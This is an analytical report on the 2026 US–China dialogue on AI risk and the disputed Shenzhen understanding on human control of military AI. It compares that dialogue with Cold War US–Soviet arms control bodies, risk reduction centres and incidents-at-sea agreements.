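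The arrangement also gives the officials handling AI direct access to the presidents. He Lifeng sat in on the leaders' September and November talks, and Bessent speaks publicly for Trump on AI. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last. That is a reasonable reading of the intention, but the AI talks have no published schedule beyond November and no known office of their own, so they would probably suffer if the trade talks broke down.

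Another drawback is that the same two officials now deal with both trade disputes and AI risk, although the Brookings roadmap for the first dialogue had advised keeping American chip controls off the agenda. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips. The measures also covered chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported a warm meeting, with the disputes over AI chips and export controls still open. The chip measures evidently did not stop the leaders from discussing AI, but they might have more effect on a negotiation in which China had to give something up.

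No defence official is known to have taken part, which is the larger weakness for anyone who wants limits on weapons. Li and Yan named three Chinese officials at the September talks: Foreign Minister Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Cai Qi, who runs Xi's office in the Communist Party. According to *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), another Chinese-language Xinhua report, the same three attended in Shenzhen with Huang Kunming, the Party secretary of the surrounding province. None of the four holds a military post.

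Both lists end with "and others", so a military officer could have attended. There is even less evidence about New York, since neither Berkowitz nor Stan lists the delegations, though neither mentions a defence official there. Both governments chose economic officials to lead, and the available accounts don't name any soldiers who may have been present.

This matters less at the leaders' own meetings, because Trump and Xi can settle any question about their forces. It becomes a problem when they hand the result to Bessent and He, who have no authority over those forces.

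### The round due in November

Bessent described the dialogue most fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also expected them to set up the direct channel for serious incidents. He added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

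This was a programme for commercial AI. Experts from the two countries can compare how companies test models before public release without revealing much that is secret, but test results for a targeting system would show an enemy where it fails. The phrase about human judgement might extend to weapons, but as Reuters reported the speech, Bessent was talking about "this technology" in general and did not single out its military use.

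On 17 November, the talks were still pending, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No one had said publicly who would staff the incident channel. As of 5 December 2026, there is no known English-language report that the November round took place. Chinese-language outlets may have covered a meeting that the English-language press missed, or the two governments may have met without announcing it.

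Xinhua's accounts of the Shenzhen summit and the Reuters report of Bessent's interview afterwards mention neither a round of the dialogue nor the incident channel. The two sides may still have counted the summit as the November round, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. That would be generous, because a conversation between presidents is a poor substitute for the exchange on testing methods he had described. If the round was delayed, the SI Dialogue missed its only published date within ten weeks of its creation.

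### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The claim that they agreed on military AI comes from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day. A Reuters report on AsiaOne quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then narrowed this to "major military actions", and later to the launch of a major military operation. Ministers would have to find out which of these the presidents meant, and what counts as major. Bessent ranked the agreement among the trip's main achievements and said competition over AI would not affect it.

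China's account is much more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI, and should ensure that it "always remains under human control". There is no reference to armed forces, weapons or military operations. The longer Chinese version by Yang and Wang has the same sentence on AI and nothing more from Xi on the subject.

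The form of the sentence is as significant as the missing word "military". Xinhua attributes it to Xi, as advice about what the two countries should do. The same report describes an actual agreement to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Beijing therefore presented the statement on AI as Xi's own rather than as something both sides had accepted.

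Yang and Wang also report that Trump proposed more cooperation in agricultural products, energy and "super intelligence", a remark that Xinhua's English version leaves out. This paraphrase of Trump is the only place in these accounts where China uses the American term. AI appears there as another field for doing business together.

No known Chinese statement confirms what Bessent said, but that probably doesn't mean Xi never agreed to it. China's delegate had told the REAIM summit in February that weapon systems must always remain under human control, which goes further than what Bessent described. China's first account of Lima also left out military AI, and only its second mentioned it. An omission on the day of a summit therefore proves little, but more than two weeks have passed since Shenzhen with no known second account.

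The American version also warrants caution. After the May summit, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. The Arms Control Association noted that Chinese statements affirmed neither. Xi may have said something in Shenzhen that Bessent fairly took as agreement, but Beijing has not committed itself in public, and a Chinese official could truthfully tell a later meeting that no text exists.

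That day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a "Declaration toward Peace", which repeated the old formula that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. It set no timetable for that dialogue, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists its other subjects as reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel and the reach of international courts, but not AI. A sentence on human control of nuclear weapons would have fitted easily beside the one on nuclear war, and Xi had already accepted such a sentence in 2024. Russia's earlier opposition to such language may be why the declaration has none.

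### How far the talks meet the May proposal

The New York talks met Lyons's end-of-year deadline and were as senior as he wanted, with a vice premier, one step above a minister, on the Chinese side. They also took place between two summits and prepared decisions for the second, as a channel between summits should. But AI shared the agenda with trade, and the only known details of the AI discussion concern an alert system and the risks of advanced models. The published record shows no session by either government devoted to military red lines.

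Some of Lyons's proposals have civilian counterparts in the SI Dialogue. He proposed common standards for testing autonomous systems, and Bessent offered to compare methods for testing commercial models. The incident channel would resemble the hotline Lyons wanted for AI "glitches" if the two sides decide that it covers military ones. The dialogue has no counterpart to his proposal to limit AI in battle management.

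The comparison is least favourable on the item Lyons put first, a written and verifiable commitment that humans will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is broader because it covers major military actions, which could be entirely conventional. It is also less firmly recorded than the Lima statement, because the only public evidence for it is the US treasury secretary's word.

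The SI Dialogue is only partly established as a standing dialogue. It has a name and a stated purpose, but the next date expected in September no longer holds and it needs a new one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne reports that they are expected to deal with the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, but the two presidents could still instruct their own officials to write the Shenzhen understanding into the action plan that both sides have already agreed to draw up. They could also name someone from each defence establishment to work on it. Bessent says he is approaching the Miami meeting from "a very realistic point of view".

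## How US and Soviet officials worked between summits

The US–China dialogue on AI has no published date for its next round and no known staff of its own. The American and Soviet officials who supervised the first limits on nuclear weapons had a regular schedule and their own staff. This arrangement came out of SALT, the model Lyons chose for talks on military AI. From 1973 the officials met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session. In 1985 the two foreign ministers began a separate series of meetings to prepare for summits, and in 1988 the defence ministers started to meet as well.

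### The Standing Consultative Commission

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles, because a country that could defend all its territory might feel safe enough to strike first. The accompanying Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side. Both left some practical points unsettled, such as how a crew had to dismantle an old silo for it to count as destroyed. The treaty therefore created a Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), where officials could agree on such procedures, exchange information, propose amendments and discuss suspected breaches. They could also raise "situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about something odd without alleging a violation.

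The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required the commission to hold at least two sessions a year. Dates in the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) suggest that sessions lasted from just over two weeks to eleven weeks. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy, two secretaries and as many advisers as it liked. In 1976 the American commissioner was a civilian, Sidney Graybeal, and his deputy was Brigadier General Frank Serio. The Soviet commissioner was a general, G. I. Ustinov, and his deputy was a civilian, Viktor Karpov.

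Graybeal had studied foreign missiles at the CIA for 14 years and then helped negotiate SALT. He and his successor, Robert Buchheim, described the commission's work to senators in a secret hearing. The government soon declassified the transcript, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), which also contains an official report on each dispute up to that point.

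A compliance question normally began with American intelligence, which compared what it saw in the Soviet Union with the text of the agreements. Officials from several agencies, working under the National Security Council, reviewed anything doubtful, and the president decided whether to raise it. The US commissioner then gave his Soviet counterpart advance notice where possible, made a formal statement at the session and reported the answer to Washington. Between sessions, the two men could send each other messages, and American intelligence kept watching the site. A senior intelligence officer sat on the US delegation to make sure nobody revealed how Washington had found out.

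The Standing Consultative Commission's regulations kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish. Buchheim acknowledged that this conflicted with the American preference for openness, but thought it had made the exchanges more candid. He said the word "cheating" was used in the private sessions, where the Soviets tolerated it much better than in public. The Soviets complained when American newspapers speculated about violations before a session in early 1975, and again when the US government published a paper on compliance in 1978. According to Graybeal, the rule never gave either commissioner a veto over what his government could release.

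### Disputes the commission could settle

The most delicate early case concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The treaty prohibited testing such radars "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles, because a country might otherwise turn its air defences into a nationwide missile defence. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking missiles during Soviet tests. The Soviets might have been taking a first step towards a forbidden defence, or just using a convenient radar to measure their own test flights, which the treaty allowed.

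US officials took some time to check their facts before raising their suspicion that the Soviets had tested an air defence radar in an ABM mode. The Soviets denied this and pointed out that the ABM Treaty did not limit radars used for range safety or measurement. The suspicious activity stopped a short time later. The Soviets never admitted wrongdoing, and nobody outside Moscow could be sure why they stopped, but US officials had got what they wanted without publishing their evidence.

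In November 1978 the commissioners turned the dispute into a rule by completing the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* on test ranges and the use of air defence radars there. In *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, the American commissioner added that a missile merely crossing a radar's field of view would not count as the radar tracking it. Further doubts would go back to the commission. The two sides developed the rule again in 1985, so specialists worked on a four-word phrase in the treaty, on and off, for about a decade.

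Other cases were easier because officials could count the launchers. The SCC finished its procedures for destroying surplus launchers in June 1974, and the two foreign ministers, Henry Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko, signed them in Moscow two weeks later. The Soviets had to destroy an older launcher for each new submarine launcher above a limit of 740, within four months of the submarine's first sea trials. By early 1976, they were late in destroying 41 launchers. They told the Americans before the Americans complained, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to start no more sea trials with replacement launchers until they had finished. According to the official report, they kept both promises, but the columnist Jack Anderson, citing intelligence sources, said that the work continued until October.

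The Americans changed their behaviour too. They had been covering missile silos with large shelters to keep out the weather during construction, and the Soviets objected that the shelters blocked their satellites' view. The US denied any breach but cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. The Soviets also asked about 177 disused American launchers, some of which the US government had already sold. Graybeal thought they raised this partly to balance the American complaints.

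The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) could do much less when the two governments had never agreed on a limit. During SALT, the Americans tried to define a "heavy" missile by its volume. The Soviets refused, so the US delegation announced its own definition and said it expected Moscow to respect it. Moscow then built the SS-19, which was big enough to count as heavy under the American definition. Washington complained in the SCC, but the Soviets had broken no agreed limit, and the SALT II negotiators had to settle the question. Graybeal concluded that unilateral statements carried no weight with the Soviets. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding has the same weakness unless Beijing confirms it.

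### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American intelligence found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, where they would be poorly placed to direct a defence of the interior. This one was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory.

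The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked his counterpart to halt construction of the radar while they discussed it. The exchange is known from a leaked secret report described in Gertz's (1985) *Washington Times* article, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, so this is an American version. Viktor Starodubov, the Soviet commissioner, called the charge "groundless" and said that the radar would track objects in space. Ellis replied that the radar could not follow the launch or landing of Soviet spacecraft from its location, and that it closely resembled early-warning radars the Soviets had acknowledged elsewhere. Starodubov still refused to halt construction.

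The SCC could not impose penalties (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense and a leading critic of arms control, dismissed it as "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" when, in his view, the problem was violations. Perle was right about Krasnoyarsk, but in the spring of 1985, while that dispute was deadlocked, the commissioners still signed two technical understandings, one of them on the air defence radars they had been discussing since the SA-5 affair.

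Some Soviet officials knew the American complaint was correct. In a December 1986 note, since published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. Another Soviet paper in the same collection suggested that, as a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries agreed not to leave the treaty for ten years. It also advised handling lesser American accusations in the SCC rather than at the summit.

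By 1988 Washington was pressing its case mostly outside the SCC. It proposed skipping the second SCC session that year, although the rules required one, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. In July the national security adviser, Colin Powell, sent Reagan a paper with two options (*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*). They differed on whether to declare a "material breach", which would have given the United States a legal ground for suspending the treaty. Under both, Washington would sign no new treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviets had dealt with the radar.

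Experts from the two countries met in Geneva that October. The Americans insisted that this was not an SCC meeting, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1988). Karpov, the former deputy commissioner, led the Soviet team. The Soviets listed six technical reasons why the radar could not give early warning and offered to make it part of an international space centre. The Americans wanted the buildings and their foundations demolished.

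At a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze finally told US Secretary of State James Baker that Moscow would dismantle the station. A month later he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He implied that the armed forces had misled civilian leaders, who had needed time to learn the whole truth. This is only partly convincing, because Katayev's note shows that someone close to those leaders had understood the problem nearly three years earlier.

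Shevardnadze also told parliament that removing the radar would clear the way for a treaty on strategic arms, so the American refusal to sign one probably had some effect. Mikhail Gorbachev's wider change of policy may have mattered as much. Either way, giving up the radar meant overruling the people who had built it, which no SCC commissioner had the authority to do.

### The foreign ministers' meetings, 1985–1991

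George Shultz, Baker's predecessor, first met Shevardnadze in Helsinki in July 1985. The two men worked through a fixed agenda of human rights, regional conflicts, relations between the two countries, and arms control. Baker kept this agenda and in 1989 added a fifth heading for problems that crossed borders, such as pollution and drugs. Because the list was fixed, nobody had to bargain before each meeting over what to discuss, and the arms control specialists could keep working when talks on Afghanistan stalled.

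Shultz and Shevardnadze brought specialists to their meetings. While the two ministers talked, groups of these officials met in nearby rooms, drafted what they could, and reported back before the ministers parted. The ministers then settled each disputed point, sent it back with new instructions, or left it for the leaders. The two governments also relied on permanent negotiators in Geneva. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from one 1988 meeting records that Shevardnadze spoke of continuing the dialogue in both the working group and the Geneva negotiations.

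An upcoming summit gave negotiators a deadline. In September 1987 Shultz and Shevardnadze agreed in principle on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December. But the deadline worked only because the text was nearly ready. In early 1988 Shultz and Shevardnadze met about once a month, partly in the hope of finishing a treaty on long-range weapons for the Moscow summit at the end of May. That treaty, known as START, was not signed until July 1991.

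### From crisis centres to a message link

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are an example of how a small agreement moved through this system. In 1982 two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow to exchange information about missile launches, nuclear accidents and incidents at sea, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. They took the idea to the Senate in a bipartisan resolution in 1984. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Blechman and Krepon, 1986) made a similar proposal, which the two senators helped persuade the Reagan administration to accept.

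Both governments then moved it forward in stages:

| Date | Who met | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev, Geneva | Told experts to explore the idea |
| May and August 1986 | Experts, Geneva | Informal discussions |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev, Reykjavik | Approved formal negotiations |
| January and May 1987 | Negotiators, Geneva | Agreed text |
| 15 September 1987 | Shultz and Shevardnadze, Washington | Signature |

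The dates come from the State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) and a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. The experts and negotiators met for only six days over the course of a year. Although Perle scorned the SCC, he and Robert Linhard of the White House staff led the American negotiators, according to the Reagan Library (1987). Perle's role gave the Pentagon a share in the agreement from the start.

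The ministers did little of the drafting here, but their meeting set the date for signing the finished text and gave the signing an audience. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord* reported that the signing opened three days of talks on arms control, human rights and other matters. Those talks produced the agreement in principle on INF. Reagan and Shevardnadze both said they hoped the centres would lead to larger treaties at a summit.

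The signed agreement gave the centres a smaller role than Nunn and Warner had proposed, with no part in managing crises. The centres would send notices that earlier agreements already required, including warnings of some missile launches under the 1971 agreement on accidental war and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The SCC had done some of the preparatory work in the mid-1970s, when it negotiated a protocol to speed up urgent messages under the 1971 agreement. Each side could also send other messages "as a display of good will", in the words of a protocol reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1987). All messages would stay confidential unless both sides agreed otherwise.

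Reagan put the American centre in the State Department on 22 March 1988, with Assistant Secretary of State H. Allen Holmes as its first director, according to the Reagan Library (1988). The Soviets put theirs in the defence ministry. The link opened that April, and the two countries were soon using it regularly to send notices about missile movements and inspections under the INF Treaty. At the Moscow summit, the ministers agreed to use it to announce all launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least a day ahead. From 1990, the two countries also gave 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers, as the NonPro Archive's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) records. Baker and Shevardnadze had signed that agreement in Wyoming, at the meeting where Shevardnadze gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar.

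The system has grown well beyond its original purpose. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) is a short history of it by Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated a later strategic arms treaty with Russia, and Daniil Zhukov. They report that the American centre works around the clock, translates incoming messages immediately and serves 13 agreements. These agreements cover nuclear, conventional and chemical weapons, as well as cyber matters, which nobody was thinking of in 1987.

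### The defence ministers join in

US Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Soviet Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov met in Bern on 16 and 17 March 1988. Earlier defense chiefs had met at a leaders' summit, but this was their countries' first separate meeting at that level. They discussed military doctrine and how to prevent dangerous encounters between their forces. Carlucci did not accept the Soviet claim that its doctrine was purely defensive, because the forces facing Western Europe still looked equipped to attack. A diplomat could have raised the same objection, but Yazov commanded those forces and could answer for them.

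Officers had taken part at lower levels for years, including generals who sat in the SCC. At Reykjavik, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, worked through the night with the American negotiator Paul Nitze, and they agreed to limit each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. An officer of Akhromeyev's rank could accept such a limit on the spot and then defend it to the armed forces.

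The Bern meeting made contact between the two defence establishments more regular. Akhromeyev toured American bases in July 1988, and Carlucci went to Moscow in August and boarded a new Soviet bomber. In June 1989 the two countries' top officers signed an agreement on preventing dangerous military activities, which required commanders on the spot to change what they did. The defence ministers do not deserve all the credit, because relations were already improving quickly. But it made sense for officers to negotiate the agreement, because the military had to write and enforce the new orders.

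If Shevardnadze was right that the Soviet military had misled civilian officials about the Krasnoyarsk radar, that was another reason to include military officers in the talks. An American negotiator could spend years arguing with a Soviet diplomat who did not know what the radar was for. Bessent and He Lifeng may likewise each face a counterpart who does not know what his own military's AI systems are for.

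### The Strategic Stability Dialogue, 2021–2022

A later US-Russian effort also had a summit mandate and expert groups, but it lasted only a few months. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva on 16 June 2021 and promised a "deliberate and robust" Strategic Stability Dialogue to prepare for future arms control. US Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman and Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, both one level below cabinet rank, led the first two rounds in Geneva, on 28 July and 30 September.

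At the second round, the two sides created two working groups. One would consider the principles and aims of future arms control, and the other would look at "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything that worried either side, from missile defences to long-range conventional weapons. The groups were supposed to meet before a third full round.

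The crisis over Ukraine disrupted this plan. Russia massed troops near the Ukrainian border and in December demanded legal guarantees that NATO would not expand. When Sherman and Ryabkov met again on 10 January 2022, they spent the day mainly on those demands. Washington suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

Better organisation probably could not have saved the dialogue. But the invasion did not close every channel. Twenty months later, Gottemoeller and Zhukov found that the American risk reduction centre was still sending messages to Moscow. Russia also said in 2023 that it would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement, even as it suspended participation in the last treaty limiting strategic weapons. The launch notices take Moscow very little effort and protect it against a dangerous misunderstanding. In the dialogue, the two governments had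 promised only more talks, so Washington could suspend it without breaking any agreement.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Soviet and American officials argued about objects that were visible to satellites. The Krasnoyarsk radar was 22 storeys high and took years to build, which gave the Americans time to find it and complain. Changes to military AI are harder to detect, because an army can update its targeting software in an afternoon without changing how its vehicles look.

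The SCC also had a text to apply. Its members could disagree about a silo or a radar, but both governments had signed the obligations in question. On military AI, the United States and China have only the Lima statement and whatever Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen. A commission that met tomorrow could not hear a complaint about AI in targeting. It would first have to negotiate the obligations, as US and Soviet negotiators did between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has yet asked it to do that.

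Staffing might be the easiest gap to fill. The American commissioners could draw on intelligence analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers who had worked on the same agreements for years, and Karpov was still dealing with the ABM Treaty 12 years after he appeared in the CIA's list of commissioners. The United States and China both have plenty of people who understand military AI but, as far as is known, have not assigned any of them to the SI Dialogue.

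The SA-5 case is a closer parallel to AI than the missile counts are. Nobody disputed that the radar existed or that air defence radars were legal, but the two sides had to decide which uses of it were acceptable, much as negotiators would with a program that can either advise a commander or choose targets itself. They did so by describing conduct that an outsider could observe. Graybeal thought agreed definitions were essential, but he warned against making them too precise, because an exact limit encourages the other side to design around it. A definition of human control would also have to be agreed by both sides without being so exact that either could design around it.

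The risk reduction centres are probably the most useful precedent for the AI incident channel. They did not depend on either side inspecting the other's weapons, and they required giving up almost no military advantage. However, earlier agreements had already specified what the centres' operators should send when they opened, and the US–China channel would open without such a list. Officials could begin by giving notice of events that are visible from outside, such as a large exercise with uncrewed ships, before they try to agree on what counts as a software failure.

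## Talks on military incidents at sea and in the air

Some navies have written rules for conduct that the other side can observe, such as how close one warship may come to another. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a set of these rules, and their navies met every year to discuss breaches. In 1998 the United States and China also agreed to meet annually about safety at sea, but that agreement included no such rules. Soviet and American crews had far fewer dangerous encounters after their agreement, while American and Chinese crews continued to have them. In August 2022 China suspended its meetings with the United States for about twenty months.

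### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

During the 1960s, Soviet and American crews flew low over each other's ships, bumped hulls and staged mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes at the aircraft carrier USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Washington had proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions, partly because they kept the subject away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, at the Moscow summit that also produced the ABM Treaty.

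The agreement told crews what to do and what to avoid:

- Ships near each other had to keep well clear, and a ship that was watching another had to stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision.
- Nobody could hinder a formation, or a ship that was launching or recovering aircraft.
- Crews could not simulate an attack, which included aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, according to the summary by Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*.
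- They could not launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights at its bridge.
- Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships.

Each side also had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. These rules did not limit how many ships either navy had or what weapons those ships carried.

If one side thought the other had broken a rule, it passed the details through the naval attachés in the two capitals, so complaints did not have to wait for the annual review, which the two countries took turns hosting. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel led the American side at the first review, in Washington in May 1973, and Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, first deputy chief of the main navy staff, led the Soviets. *Trust Began with a Lie*, by the naval historian David Winkler (2016), describes the meeting. Weinel told his team to show no interest in Soviet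 secrets, to listen as much as they talked, and to have "no posturing, no bragging". An airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and Weinel told Alekseyev that the Americans had not finished searching it, a lie he could never explain. Alekseyev told people for the rest of the visit how honest Weinel was. Within about a week, the two sides signed a protocol extending the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

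The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese crews who were trying to recover the wreckage, and Washington protested through the agreed procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "If the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out," and the Soviets stopped. US Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth said they discussed their conduct openly at the 1984 review and tried hard to restore confidence. Captain Edward Melanson, another member of the US delegation, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because it was the only Soviet service that dealt directly with its American counterpart. These recollections are all American, and Soviet officers might describe the episode differently.

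The two navies have published little about individual cases. In a notice about the 2018 review in Moscow, the U.S. Navy (2018) called it a professional discussion and mentioned only types of encounter, such as Russian fighters intercepting American aircraft. The meetings continued after the Soviet Union collapsed and through most of the later deterioration in relations. Rear Admiral Shawn Duane led an American delegation to Moscow as late as May 2021, according to MilitarySpot's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual Consultations* (2021).

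### How much safer the sea became

Pedrozo reports a hundred incidents a year before the agreement and forty a year two years after it took effect. The figures come from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, and Pedrozo doesn't explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. Such round numbers suggest that they may be estimates. They also don't account for how often the two fleets met, so fewer incidents could reflect fewer encounters rather than safer conduct. Even if the figures are accurate, forty incidents a year hardly supports Pedrozo's statement that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe manoeuvres.

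The evidence that incidents fell is stronger than the evidence for how far they fell. Winkler, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on the agreement, also found a substantial drop in the first decade, and a review of his book by Air University, the US Air Force's education command, adds that the incidents became less severe. The agreement probably deserves a good part of the credit, though better relations between Washington and Moscow in the early 1970s might explain some of the change. Relations were bad again by 1985, yet Navy Secretary John Lehman said that year that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

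The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement was less useful when the two governments disagreed about the law. Its rules applied on the high seas, but in early 1988 two American warships sailed close to the Crimean coast to assert a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters, and Soviet ships rammed both of them. At the next annual consultation, the delegations found that they interpreted the law of the sea differently, according to Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement*. Naval officers could not resolve that disagreement themselves. Secretary of State Baker and Foreign Minister Shevardnadze resolved it at their Wyoming meeting in September 1989 with a joint statement on passage through territorial waters.

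### The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998

The US–China agreement had more senior signatories: Defense Secretary William Cohen and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed it in Beijing on 19 January 1998. But in the *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* and China's Ministry of National Defense (1998), usually known as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), the two ministries promised only to "encourage and facilitate, as appropriate, consultations" about what their forces did at sea and in the air. The agreement lists suggested topics, including search and rescue and how to interpret the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions, but doesn't prohibit any manoeuvre.

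An admiral or general heads each delegation at the annual meeting, which normally lasts two or three days. The other members can include officers who serve at sea and civilians from the defence and foreign ministries. Working groups of specialists study particular subjects and report back. The two sides set the annual agenda by consensus. Either side can also ask for a special meeting about a specific concern, but the other has to agree to it. China or the United States can therefore prevent talks about an incident by refusing to discuss it.

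The heads of delegation sign a summary in English and Chinese, which they can release. The two governments keep the details of the discussion confidential "in order to foster a free exchange of views". A side that can't attend only has to notify the other in writing, and either side can leave the agreement on three months' notice. The annual meetings fell behind schedule early on. The third took place in April 2002, more than four years after the signing, according to a statement from the Office of International Information Programs (2002), part of the US State Department.

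The worst incident under the agreement came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held the crew for eleven days. The US ambassador negotiated their release. The two militaries discussed the case at a special MMCA meeting in Guam in September and in a working group in Beijing in December. The United States maintained that the flight was lawful and that the fighter had approached unsafely, while China maintained that American reconnaissance near its coast threatened its security. Pedrozo, who had advised the Pentagon during the negotiations for the 1998 agreement, reports no settlement of the dispute.

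Later meetings seem to have been more routine. In Hawaii in November 2025, the two sides reviewed "typical cases" of encounters at sea and in the air, according to Newsgd's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). Outsiders seldom learn more than that because of the confidentiality rule. But after a meeting in Shanghai earlier that year, the Chinese navy aired the underlying dispute publicly, complaining that American reconnaissance, surveys and exercises around China could cause miscalculation and endanger Chinese sovereignty, the Gulf Times (2025) reported.

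### Why the Chinese talks achieved less

The most obvious difference is that Soviet and American officers had rules to apply. In *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, a US National Defense University study, Redden and Saunders (2012) call the 1998 agreement "vaguer" for this reason and say the two governments came to expect different things from it. But they don't think more rules would have prevented the incidents with China. Both countries had already accepted the international regulations on collisions at sea. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, made the same point in a 2011 interview. Asked whether Washington needed an incidents agreement with Beijing, he said, "We have one. It is called the rules of the road."

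Events since then partly support Redden and Saunders. In 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, and the MMCA meetings now review how well each side has followed them, as the Soviet-American reviews did. Yet American and Chinese forces have still had close encounters in the South China Sea, and the International Crisis Group found that the risk of an accidental collision had grown as both sides expanded their operations. This is an imperfect test because the 2014 rules aren't binding, but it suggests that the lack of such rules was not the main problem before 2014.

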